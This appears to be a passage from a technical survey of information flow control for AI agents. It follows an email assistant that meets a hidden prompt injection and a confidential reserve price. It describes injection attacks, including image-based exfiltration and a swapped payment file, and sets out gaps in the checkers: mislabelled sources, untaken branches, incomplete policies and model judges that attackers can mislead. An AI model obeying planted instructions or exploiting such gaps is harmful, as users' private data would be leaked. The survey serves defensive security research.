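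A drawback of AOHP is that the model cannot reason about the values. The trusted program could compare an offer with the reserve price, but the model could not explain in an email why the price is low. If the system misses a private value, as it might miss the price in E2, that value has no label to follow.

Zhao and colleagues tested this protection on one payment app, which they had built and annotated themselves. The protection passed all five checks, including whether card details appeared as placeholders and whether payments required consent. They do not report how often it misses leaks in ordinary apps, where annotations may be absent. An agent's average completion rate on 30 phone tasks also rose from 54.4% on standard Android to 75.6% on AOHP, but this comparison covers the whole system, including AOHP's faster ways of operating apps, so it is not evidence that the tracking works.

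### Wrong labels at the source

All of these methods start from the labels that data has when it enters the agent. Siddiqui and colleagues explicitly assume that these input labels are "given and correct". If one is wrong, every label computed from it can be wrong too, and the tracker will not flag the error because it has applied its rules correctly.

Suppose the reserve price is also in a spreadsheet that someone mistakenly shared with everyone on the project. If the assistant reads the price there, the label permits it to tell Marco. Or suppose a colleague forwards E3 to Dana. If the mail system marks only messages from outside senders as untrusted, it will label the forwarded copy, including its hidden instruction, as trusted.

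People can label data about themselves by hand, or software can infer the labels from tools and access lists, as Shim and colleagues describe. Labelling by hand takes work, and an access list records who can open an item, which may include more people than its owner intended. General rules can also mislabel data. GitHub's label-aware tools, which Microsoft helped to develop, treat files and reported issues in private projects as private and trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private project, any injection in it is also labelled as trusted.

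Labels can also be missing, for example when a tool does not supply them or when data leaves the system and comes back. TaintDroid could not follow information that returned to the phone in a server's reply. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the strictest label, which blocks some legitimate work but does not leak data.

Labels that are too strict are usually noticed quickly, because Dana's task fails and she complains. It is harder to notice when labels are too loose, because the log shows every action as permitted. Before relying on any label the tracker computed, the auditor should compare the labels on E1, E2 and E3 with the emails, and ask Priya who she intended to read hers.

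## Information flow control: checking labels before each action

A correct label on Dana's summary keeps the reserve price from Marco only if software checks the label before the email goes out. Information flow control adds this check, allowing or refusing each action based on the labels of the data the action would move. Microsoft describes three stages: labelling incoming data, passing the labels on to whatever the agent makes from it, and checking the labels before each tool call. Taint tracking covers the first two.

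### Why the check sits outside the model

The simplest alternative is to put the policy in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5. Without the policy, the agent made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of the test episodes that contained a threat. With the policy in its prompt, it still made them in 13% to 15% of those episodes. A second model, trained to judge each call before it ran, lowered the rate to about 8%.

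Shim and colleagues explain why such checks keep failing. If the model judges a disclosure using a conversation that an attacker can write in, whatever misleads the model also disables the check.

A label check needs no judgement of this kind. Software decides whether the summary may go to Marco by looking for his name in a list of readers. The same labels and policy always give the same decision, however persuasive the text in E3 is.

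### How FIDES works

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, puts this check into the ordinary agent loop. The part of the agent that decides on the next step is called the planner. FIDES handles each step as follows:

1. It keeps track of the label of the planner's context, and when a tool returns a field with a stricter label, it hides that field in a variable.
2. When the planner requests a tool call, FIDES replaces any variable names in it with the stored contents. The call gets the label of the context in which the planner wrote it, and each inserted value keeps its own label.
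3. A policy engine compares these labels with the policy for that tool. If the call passes, FIDES runs it. If not, FIDES refuses it and tells the planner, which can try something else.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone determined it. This addresses prompt injection, because an instruction from a stranger makes the context untrusted. The second allows a tool to send data only if every recipient is an allowed reader. This limits what the agent can disclose after an injection, but does not stop the injection from influencing the agent.

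To use a hidden value, the planner can open the variable, which adds the value's label to the context. It can instead pass the variable and a question about its contents to a quarantined model, a second language model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is at least as strict as the label of every variable the model read.

Willison proposed this division of work, known as the dual-model pattern, in 2023. One model plans and calls tools without ever reading untrusted text, which goes to a second model that can only return an answer. FIDES relaxes the pattern by hiding only the values that would make the context's label stricter.

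### Dana's request under FIDES

The planner searches the mailbox for "Harbour", and FIDES hides the text of the three emails in variables. The planner then asks the quarantined model to summarise all three. The quarantined model reads the hidden instruction in E3 and might obey it, for example by writing a misleading summary, but it cannot send anything. Its summary goes into a fourth variable, labelled untrusted and readable only by Dana.

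Next, the planner requests an email to Marco with that variable as the body. The planner had read only Dana's request when it chose the tool and the address, so the call itself is trusted. The body fails the second policy because Marco is not one of its allowed readers, so the run stops.

Dana can approve the email anyway, or the assistant can ask for a summary of E1 alone, which Marco is allowed to read. Either way, the decision does not depend on whether the summary mentions the price.

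This outcome depends on how the two policies are combined. The table shows four possible rules for sending email. In the last column, the planner has opened E3 and obeyed it. The trust test covers the call but not the text it sends.

| Rule for sending email | Summary with the price, to Marco | Summary to the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| The call must be trusted | Sent | Blocked |
| All recipients must be allowed readers | Blocked | Blocked |
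| Both conditions must hold | Blocked | Blocked |
| Either condition is enough | Sent | Blocked |

Costa and colleagues used the last rule for email in their main evaluation. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages is similar. It allows a message if the agent wrote it in a trusted context or if all its recipients may read the content, and refers any other message to the user.

The rule behind FIDES's best-known security result assumes that a disclosure was intentional if no outsider influenced the call. That is reasonable when Dana asks the assistant to send Marco the price, but not when she asks for a summary and a model includes the price in it. The rule would let the quoted price through in that case, and an auditor who checked only that FIDES was switched on would not notice.

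### Plans written as programs

FIDES checks tool calls one at a time, as the planner proposes them. Other systems have the model write its plan as a program first, so that software can track each value from line to line.

The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. For Dana's request, the planner would write something like this before it saw any email:

1. `mails = search_mail("Harbour")`
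2. `summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", mails)`
3. `send_email("Marco", summary)`

CaMeL's interpreter, the software that carries out the program, labels each value and checks the policy for each tool. E3 can change the wording of the summary, but it cannot add a fourth line or replace Marco's address, because the program was written before E3 arrived. Line 3 still fails if the policy requires Marco to be an allowed reader of everything in `summary`.

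CaMeL writes the whole plan first, so the plan has to anticipate every tool call. Stanley and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to react to what they find. They attribute this to CaMeL's structure.

The GAAP system lets a plan pass chosen results back to the model, which then writes a new plan. The labels on those results apply to every call in the new plan. Plans use a small language whose only instructions are tool calls and if-statements, which keeps the interpreter simple enough to track every flow.

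GAAP differs from FIDES and CaMeL in what it trusts. It assumes that the model, its provider and even the user's prompt may be compromised, and relies on the permissions it collects from the user. In Dana's run, it would request Dana's permission before showing Priya's email to the model, and again before sending Marco anything derived from it.

The questions are useful only if GAAP can identify who receives the data in each call, so people write short annotations for each tool. With these annotations, GAAP can request permission to share one named file with one address, when it might otherwise request permission to share all the user's files with everyone the email service can reach. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so an injection could still make the assistant delete Dana's calendar.

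GAAP blocked every attack in tests using GPT-5.6-Sol, in which the researchers tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks. Each attack succeeded on at least one task against an unprotected agent, and five still did when a second model judged the agent's calls.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that moves the check to before the program runs. The agent writes its actions in the programming language Scala, and the compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code uses. A capability is a value that a program must hold to do something, such as write to a file or contact a server.

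TACIT puts secret data in a `Classified` wrapper. Code can process the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped. If Priya's email were classified, the assistant could have a trusted local model summarise it, but the compiler would reject any program that also tried to email the summary. If the program prints a wrapped value, Dana sees the text on her own screen, while the agent sees only asterisks.

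Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, some with injected instructions and some in which the user asked for secrets directly. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The wrapper therefore changed Sonnet's average result only slightly, but with it the result no longer depended on which model the agent used.

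### Rules inside the database

When the data is in a database, the database can enforce the rule itself. FlowGuard, a system by Summers and colleagues, rewrites queries to check their provenance. Its policies have three main parts: the tables they cover, a condition on the rows that contributed to each result, and an action to take if the condition fails, which can be cancelling the query or dropping only the offending rows.

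One example policy addresses prompt injection. Every database row has a field that records whether someone has checked the row for malicious text, and new rows start as unchecked. The policy drops any result that an unchecked row contributed to, so unchecked text never reaches the agent. An administrator writes the policy once, and it applies to every agent that uses the database.

Suppose Dana's company keeps its mail in such a database, with a list of readers for each message. A policy could ensure that a query made on Marco's behalf returns nothing from E2, but it could not check the finished summary, because a model wrote it and the database has no record of which messages influenced the wording.

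*Environment Steering* (2026), a later work on the same approach, checks new rows before the database stores them. It acknowledges that the method does not natively cover multi-step runs, text that a model has transformed, or tools that act on the outside world. For an email assistant, database rules can limit what goes into the context, but the assistant's output needs a separate control.

### What the AgentDojo results show

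Researchers have tested most of these systems on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or finding a hotel, and 36 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by planting instructions in the data. Researchers count how many attacks succeed and how many user tasks the agent completes. They need both counts because an agent that refused to do anything would block every attack but complete no tasks.

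With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES. The benchmark recorded three successes, but Costa and colleagues examined them and did not count them as real. In some cases of this kind, the benchmark had counted a tool call that FIDES blocked. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES.

The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked, averaged over the four settings.

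| Planner | Policy checks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Basic | On | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | Off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES | On | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. These figures are percentage points, and the basic planner has the same checks as FIDES. Compared with an agent that has no checks, FIDES's completion rate was 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

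The security result also depends on ideal labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. They hid data only when it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was confidential. The result is therefore good evidence that the check works when the labels are right, but little evidence about the kind of oversharing Dana has to worry about.

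Newer models have not removed this drawback. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| System | Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
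| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | On | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | On | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Even without policy checks, very few attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Garby and colleagues point out that in about two thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include. Writing the plan first stops these attacks without labels. On this test, CaMeL's checks blocked only a few more attacks and prevented it from completing nearly half of the tasks it could complete without them. The checks would matter more for a leak like Dana's, where the plan is what the user asked for and the problem is in the data.

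The pattern is similar on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports results for CaMeL and for ELBA, a system that checks the types in an agent's program. With Claude Opus 4.8, policies reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed from 16 to 6 and the number ELBA completed from 16 to 9. With Claude Sonnet 5, CaMeL's total fell from 13 to 4 and ELBA's from 14 to 8.

*SecureClaw* (2026) found that, over the whole benchmark, CaMeL allowed none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The SecureClaw system, which keeps the step-by-step loop, completed 59 tasks and allowed 4 attacks.

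GAAP looks much better on this measure, since it completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent with GPT-5.6-Sol. But AgentDojo does not specify who may receive which data, so Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every disclosure. The result shows that the planning language does little harm to the agent's work, but the test did not measure how many tasks the agent would complete if the user sometimes refused.

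### Where the guarantee stops

These guarantees cover only the channels that pass through the checker. As tested, FIDES checks tool calls but treats the agent's reply to its user as harmless. EchoLeak stole data through an image in this kind of reply. FIDES's email policy refuses messages that contain untrusted links, and Costa and colleagues note that the same check could cover replies. An auditor has to find out whether the product being audited checks replies this way.

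Coding agents are harder to cover because a single shell command can include many reads and transmissions. *ActPlane* (2026) compared ways of enforcing project rules on 190 recorded runs of a coding agent. With Qwen3.6-27B as the model, flow control in the style of FIDES led to the right outcome in 48.9% of the runs. Hidden channels don't explain all of the failures, because the score also reflects mistakes in translating the written rules into policies and whether the agent recovered after a block. TACIT's compiler guarantee also stops applying once the agent starts an outside program, and safety then depends on which programs the administrator allowed.

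The label tracking can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into text, the result counted as trusted. They also found that CaMeL restarts failed programs from ordinary code that does not track labels. A secret can affect whether the policy blocks an attempt, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret piece by piece.

Attacks can also succeed when the checker works correctly but its policy is incomplete. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated an attacker in full control of the model by inserting malicious tool calls directly into the run. Of 609 such attacks, 18 succeeded despite the checks, and in 4 of those, the policy lacked a rule for a particular pair of actions. *SPA* points out that detailed policies for each tool can express more than simple labels, but the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

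Even with complete coverage and correct labels, FIDES guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, meaning that protected content does not flow into what the agent sends. Someone who can see which actions the agent took may still learn something from its choices, as in the example of the revealing meeting.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to read the outsider's email, E3, and carry out any reasonable request in it. The planner cannot choose the next step without opening E3, but doing so makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks any consequential action.

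Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. They make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of the tasks in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a label check cannot distinguish from a prompt injection.

A system can let the quarantined model return a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which the planner can read without losing its trusted status. This makes more tasks possible but lets a little information through.

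Spreading the work over several agents helps only partly. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents that pass labelled data to one another and cannot relax the labels. They measured the share of tool calls that either introduced sensitive data or came after the agent had encountered some. This share fell when agents could communicate directly instead of through a coordinator, and when only a few agents held the sensitive tools. Adding agents also reduced it, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading. The simulation contained no language models and treated every sensitive call as lost work, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

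### How the defenders reply

The systems' designers have several answers to the loss of completed tasks, one of which is that part of the loss is deliberate. Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and concluded that most of the failures were intended, because the tasks required actions based on untrusted data. According to Garby and colleagues, *Language-Based Agent Control* likewise observes that many tasks involve flows that no secure policy would allow. This answer is fair for a payment that depends on a stranger's file, but it is less convincing for Dana's summary, which FIDES would block even if it left out the price.

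Better models also recover some of the loss. GPT-4o sometimes failed because it confused variable names or made tool calls that the task did not need. With o1, FIDES completed 11 percentage points more of the tasks with checks on. CaMeL's results with much newer models suggest that this improvement has limits, at least when the planner must write the whole program in advance.

A third answer is to ask a person only when a check fails. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES. With o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7% of AgentDojo's tasks and required 36.8 human approvals in total. Prudentia completed 73.2% with 19.2 approvals. Both completion rates are far above FIDES's earlier ones, but they include tasks that continued because a person approved a call the policy would have blocked.

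GAAP asked an average of 1.5 questions per task over 100 tasks, which suggests how many an ordinary user might face. It would have asked 3.8 per task if it had not stored earlier answers. Because people readily approve dangerous requests, the number of questions matters for security as well as convenience. Microsoft argues that labels can also improve the questions, since the dialog can name the person who would gain access to the data. This seems likely to help, but Microsoft gives no measurements.

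Another approach is to give the agent steps that could make a refused action acceptable, as *APPA* (2026) does. In its tests, task completion ranged from 64.2% to 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

Randori instead lets the plan include a permission to rely on a particular untrusted source, such as a file the user named. The planner sets this permission before it reads the file, so the file cannot influence the choice. With MiMo-v2.5, this raised the number of completed banking tasks from 26 to 31 of 48. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this permission. The user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Because the user had told the agent to trust the file, labels could not distinguish the right instructions from the wrong ones.

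Odersky and colleagues also tested whether writing checked programs makes agents worse at ordinary work. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. On a set of software repairs, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% when writing Scala and 43.3% when calling tools in the usual way.

Security also makes agents slower and more expensive to run. GAAP took 188 seconds per task on average, compared with 28 for an unprotected agent, and model charges were 2.9 times as high. That may be acceptable for a weekly summary, but less so for an assistant that Dana uses all day.

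### What an auditor can examine

With enforcement, an auditor can examine the checker and its policy once and reach a conclusion that covers every run that went through them, instead of reading each run to find out whether the assistant disclosed the price. Microsoft describes the resulting system as one "with guarantees you can audit".

The policy is the best place to start because it is short and exact. In Dana's case, the auditor would check whether the rule for sending email requires an allowed-reader check even when the call is trusted. As the table of rules shows, this determines whether the quoted price can reach Marco.

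The checker takes more work to audit. GAAP has about 6,200 lines of code. The reusable part of TACIT has only about 1,000, but its guarantee also depends on the Scala compiler. Garby and colleagues provide computer-checked proofs that their interpreter enforces its flow rules for every program it runs. An auditor who accepts the proofs can skip the interpreter's code, but still has to check the labels, the policies and each place where a plan marks untrusted data as trusted.

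When a system writes its plan first, an auditor can also inspect the plan before any data moves. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks a CaMeL program against its policies before the program runs. It could cover 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo, such as the rule that a new password must come from a trusted source. The other six depend on facts known only during the run. The rule about Marco probably does too, because the plan shows that he will receive a summary but not which emails the search will find or who may read them.

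The auditor then has to show that the examination applies to the run in question. This requires a list of every way data can leave the agent, evidence that the checker covers each one, and a record of which version of the policy was in force. The auditor can also send a harmless marked message that the policy should block and confirm that the message is blocked.

Finally, the log has to record any refusals that a person overrode. If FIDES blocked the email to Marco and Dana approved it anyway, Marco received the price even though the checker worked correctly.

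## Explicit and implicit flows: what the record of one run cannot prove

Suppose the log of Dana's run is complete and nobody overrode a refusal. It shows that the assistant read E2, then emailed Marco a summary of the schedule and a proposal to meet on Thursday. The email to Marco does not contain the price in any wording. The auditor still has to find out whether the assistant proposed the meeting because of the price, and cannot do so from the log alone.

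### How the price can reach Marco

An explicit flow occurs when content from a source appears, copied or reworded, in what the agent sends. An implicit flow occurs when content from a source affects which action the agent takes without appearing in it. The difference is easiest to see in an ordinary program:

- Explicit: `body = "The reserve is " + price`
- Implicit: `if price < 500000: propose_meeting()`

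The explicit version builds the text of the email from the reserve price, while the implicit version uses the price only to choose an action. If Marco knows the condition, he can tell that the reserve price is below 500,000 when he receives a proposal, and that it is at least 500,000 when he doesn't.

Implicit flows do not need an attacker. *We are Family* notes that they also occur in programs written by trusted programmers. Costa and colleagues describe a harmless-looking task in which a user asks an assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. Anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the mailbox.

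### Noninterference

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), rules out both explicit and implicit flows. By their definition, Priya does not interfere with Marco if deleting all her commands would not change anything he can observe. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* call the definition elegant but question how to apply it to systems that store sensitive files, because it assumes that information enters through commands.

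A later version changes the secret instead of deleting commands, which suits an email already in the mailbox. Let *O*(*m*, *s*) be everything Marco can observe when the secret is *s* and everything else, including Dana's request, is *m*. An agent that always acts the same way on the same input satisfies noninterference towards Marco if

*O*(*m*, *s*₁) = *O*(*m*, *s*₂) for every *m* and every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂.

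An assistant that quotes the price fails, because the email changes when the price does. An assistant that uses the price to decide whether to propose a meeting also fails, because Marco receives a proposal when the price is 480,000 but not when it is 600,000.

### Explicit secrecy

FIDES aims instead for explicit secrecy, a property that *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) introduced to describe what taint tracking achieves. The test keeps the steps of a run fixed and changes only the secret data. The program fails if the recipient would then see something different.

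Suppose the steps were "read E2, copy the figure into an email, send it". If the reserve price were 600,000, the same steps would send Marco a different figure, so quoting the price violates explicit secrecy. If the steps were "read E2, send a proposal to meet", the proposal would be the same whatever the price. It therefore passes the test even though it reveals something about the price, because the test keeps the steps fixed when another price would have led to different ones.

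Costa and colleagues chose this property because noninterference "would be too restrictive". They say it would essentially forbid an agent from doing anything outsiders can observe after any tool call that might have read a secret. Under noninterference, Dana's assistant could not send Marco even the schedule once the mailbox search had returned E2. They note that TaintDroid and web browsers make the same compromise.

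Explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference on implicit flows, but it can also be stricter. Suppose a program sends the price if the price is zero, and otherwise sends zero. It always sends zero, so it satisfies noninterference, but it violates explicit secrecy because one branch copies the price into the message.

The strength of explicit secrecy also depends on which parts of a system count as data and which as control, a choice that Schoepe and colleagues leave to the system's designer. Counting everything as control lets every program pass, while counting everything as data turns the property into a form of noninterference. The distinction is less clear in a language model, because the text in its context is both information and the basis for its next action.

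In the formal model of FIDES, stored files and emails count as data, while the conversation counts as control. Read literally, the definition treats whatever the model wrote as fixed, so it would allow the model to copy a price from the conversation into an email. The software is stricter because it gives that email the label of everything in the context. An auditor should therefore examine the label check and its policy rather than rely on the theorem's name. That name can vary even within one paper. Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem in their introduction and with explicit secrecy later.

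### The argument from two assistants

One hypothetical assistant proposes a meeting only if the reserve is below 500,000, while another proposes a meeting whenever it sends someone a schedule.

| Reserve price in E2 | Assistant that uses the price | Assistant that ignores the price |
|---|---|---|
| 480,000 | Summary and proposal | Summary and proposal |
| 600,000 | Summary alone | Summary and proposal |

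Only the assistant that ignores the price satisfies noninterference. At 480,000, however, both can produce the same log, entry for entry. The general argument is:

1. Noninterference depends on what the recipient would observe in runs that differ only in the secret.
2. A log records one run, with one value of the secret.
3. The same log could come from an agent that would have acted differently with another secret, or from one that would not.
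4. Therefore no single log can establish noninterference.

Better logging does not help, because the missing information is about a run that never happened. A single log cannot strictly disprove noninterference either, since an agent that wrote "480,000" in every email would leave the same record as one that copied the figure from Priya. A real assistant is unlikely to do that, so a quoted price is strong evidence of a flow, but a proposal to meet is weak evidence because assistants have many ordinary reasons to propose meetings.

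In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call the record of one execution a trace. A trace property is a rule that each trace satisfies or breaks on its own, such as "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file". An auditor can check one log against such a rule. A hyperproperty is a rule about the whole set of traces a system can produce. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether it allows one trace depends on which other traces the system could produce.

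Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty. They do not claim that all such policies are, because researchers have no agreed definition of an information-flow policy. Rushby (2001), in *Security Requirements Specifications*, had already argued that determining from a trace whether information flowed requires knowing which other traces exist. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, also treats information flow as a relationship between executions.

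The most disputable claim is that leaking and harmless agents can leave the same log. An auditor with an ordinary program's source code could read the condition `price < 500000` and know whether the program leaks. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that an agent's equivalent of this condition lies inside the language model, where nobody can inspect it. The assistant's written reasoning may offer a lead, but finding none there proves little.

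### Rerunning the task with another price

The auditor can produce the missing run by copying the mailbox, changing 480,000 to 600,000, replacing the real tools with simulated ones and repeating Dana's request. If the agent always acts the same way on the same input and the proposal disappears, the auditor has disproved noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider use the term "2-safety" for rules whose violation can be shown with two traces.

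If the proposal remains, the auditor has ruled out much less. The assistant may use a threshold of 700,000, which testing these two prices would not reveal. If prices are in whole thousands below one million, 999 runs would cover every price, but only for this mailbox, this request and this wording of E2.

The changed mailbox must also be consistent. Rushby warns that removing one event from a history can make the history impossible, and that the changes made to repair it may then cause the difference under investigation. If another email still gives the deposit as 48,000, a tenth of the old price, the assistant might propose a meeting to clear up the discrepancy. The NeuroTaint system in *Ghost in the Agent* avoids a full rerun by asking a model whether the action would still have happened without the source, but the confidence estimate for the answer comes from the same model.

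A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same mailbox can lead to a proposal in one run and none in the next. The auditor therefore needs many more reruns to compare how often the assistant proposes a meeting at each price.

Suppose that a reserve of 480,000 triggers the proposal in a share *p* of runs, and that the proposal never occurs otherwise. If the runs are independent, the formula for repeated leaks, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance of seeing the proposal at least once in *n* runs at 480,000. For *p* = 5%, 58 runs give a chance just under 95% and 59 runs a chance just over it. The number rises quickly as the effect becomes rarer:

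| Share of runs with the proposal | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic applies when the original log contains a proposal and the auditor reruns the task at 600,000. If the assistant proposes a meeting in 5% of runs whatever the price, a single rerun will contain no proposal 95% of the time. The auditor would need 59 reruns without a proposal before chance became an unlikely explanation, because the probability of that result is just under 5%.

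These cases are favourable because the proposal never occurs at one of the prices. The assistant might instead propose a meeting in 25% of runs at 480,000 and in 20% at 600,000. The auditor would then need about 1,100 runs at each price for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

Repeating one task many times also gives little evidence about other tasks. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, their agent resisted attack in all 141 runs, which covered 47 pairings of a task and an attack, each run three times. They calculated the uncertainty from the 47 pairings because repeated runs of one pairing are not separate evidence about other pairings. At 95% confidence, the true resistance rate could therefore be as low as 92.4%.

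An auditor has to compare the probabilities of actions as well as lists of possible actions. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is. But if the three choices are equally likely, the output matches the secret two thirds of the time, so an observer learns something about the secret.

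The example also shows that a change can create a leak even if it only removes possible behaviours. A version of the system that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs that the original could also have produced, but it reveals the secret every time. An update that makes a language model more consistent could have the same effect, so the auditor should repeat the test on the new version.

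### Verifying the program that enforces the rules

Another reply is that the auditor should examine the software that controls the agent, since a proof about that software can cover unrecorded runs. Rushby explains that a checker cannot enforce noninterference directly, because it has to decide from the run so far. Instead, it enforces a stricter rule about single runs, and someone proves that any system obeying the rule satisfies noninterference.

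For Dana, such a rule could be "send nothing to Marco after reading E2". The proof would rule out the leak, so the log would only have to show that the run went through the checker. This reply works where a proof exists, but it does not refute the one-log argument, because the evidence for noninterference comes from the proof, not the log.

*Causality Laundering* offers a rule of this kind for refusals. If the checker blocks an email containing the price and the assistant then proposes a meeting, the refusal may have influenced the proposal. The system records a possible causal link from the blocked action to the later one and checks for such links on any path to a sink. The rule can flag harmless actions, but it needs only one run.

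Rules about single runs are easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, the system that writes its plan as a program, can miss a leak through a branch that the program does not take. An example for Dana would be:

1. `meet = True`
2. `wait = True`
3. `if price < 500000: wait = False`
4. `if wait: meet = False`
5. `if meet: propose_meeting()`

At 480,000, the program sets `wait` to False, and the tracker gives `wait` the price's label. The program then skips the instruction that would change `meet`, so `meet` stays True, keeps its unrestricted label, and the proposal goes out. At 600,000, `wait` stays True, so the program sets `meet` to False. Neither variable gets the price's label, because the program never changed `wait`. Whether Marco receives a proposal depends only on the price, but the label on `meet` doesn't show this in either run. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton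 described this pattern in 1974.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, to close such gaps, and wrote their Randori agent in it. The language's rules are exact enough for mathematical proof. A program can add a message to a conversation with a model, receive a response, continue in a temporary copy of the conversation, or clear the conversation. It can also run code that the model writes.

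Every value has a label, and the conversation's label is at least as strict as the label of every message the program has added to it. A program for Dana could open a temporary copy of the conversation, show E2 to the model there, ask a question and discard the copy. The answer would keep E2's label, but the main conversation would remain unrestricted.

The language also handles the untaken branch. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program tells the model that *x* is false, tells it to make *x* true only if a secret is true, and then asks for *x*. The interpreter stops the run when a decision based on the secret would add a message to an unrestricted conversation. If it allowed the message and only tightened the label, the run without the message would still be labelled public.

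The main theorem is a form of noninterference for programs with random results. Suppose two mailboxes differ only in E2, which Marco may not read. The theorem requires the probabilities of what Marco can observe to match, except for differences that unfinished runs could explain. A run that a label check stops counts as unfinished. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the shares of unfinished runs for the two mailboxes, then

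difference in what Marco observes ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2,

where the difference is half the sum of the gaps between the probabilities of each finished outcome. If 2% of runs are unfinished at one price and 4% at the other, the difference is at most 3%. If the checker stops every run at one price and none at the other, the limit is 50%, and Marco can infer which case applies from whether he receives anything. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the checker rarely has to stop a run.

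Garby and colleagues also prove that relabelling untrusted data as trusted cannot release secrets, whatever an attacker writes in that data. They further prove that the interpreter that calls the model behaves as the calculus describes. They wrote these proofs in a language called Lean, and a computer checked them.

The theorems do not assume that the model is honest or competent, but they do rest on other assumptions:

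- The program contains all its data sources and tools. A real mail service is outside it, and Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation.
- The model's responses follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the current conversation. A service that used one customer's conversation to answer another's would not fit this description.
- For a practical agent, the developer has labelled the sources correctly and placed a check at every sensitive sink.

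Judging by the calculus, Costa and colleagues appear to have overstated how much noninterference restricts an agent. Noninterference restricts actions whose choice depended on a secret, not every action after a secret enters the system. Dana's assistant could therefore search the mailbox, leave E2 unread and still send Marco the schedule. It could not read the price to decide whether to propose a meeting to Marco, because that choice would leak information about the price.

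### Accepting the weaker property

An organisation may decide that blocking copied and reworded content is enough. A study of JavaScript programs by Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) supports this for ordinary software. Lightweight taint tracking was sufficient for most of the security problems they examined. Some privacy-related code required more, but they found no evidence that tracking hidden implicit flows revealed problems that simpler methods had missed.

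This is reasonable for Dana's meeting if nobody is attacking her assistant. Marco can learn at most which side of a threshold the price is on from a single proposal, and only if he guesses the rule. The auditor's report should then state that the email contained nothing copied or reworded from E2, without claiming that Marco learned nothing about the price.

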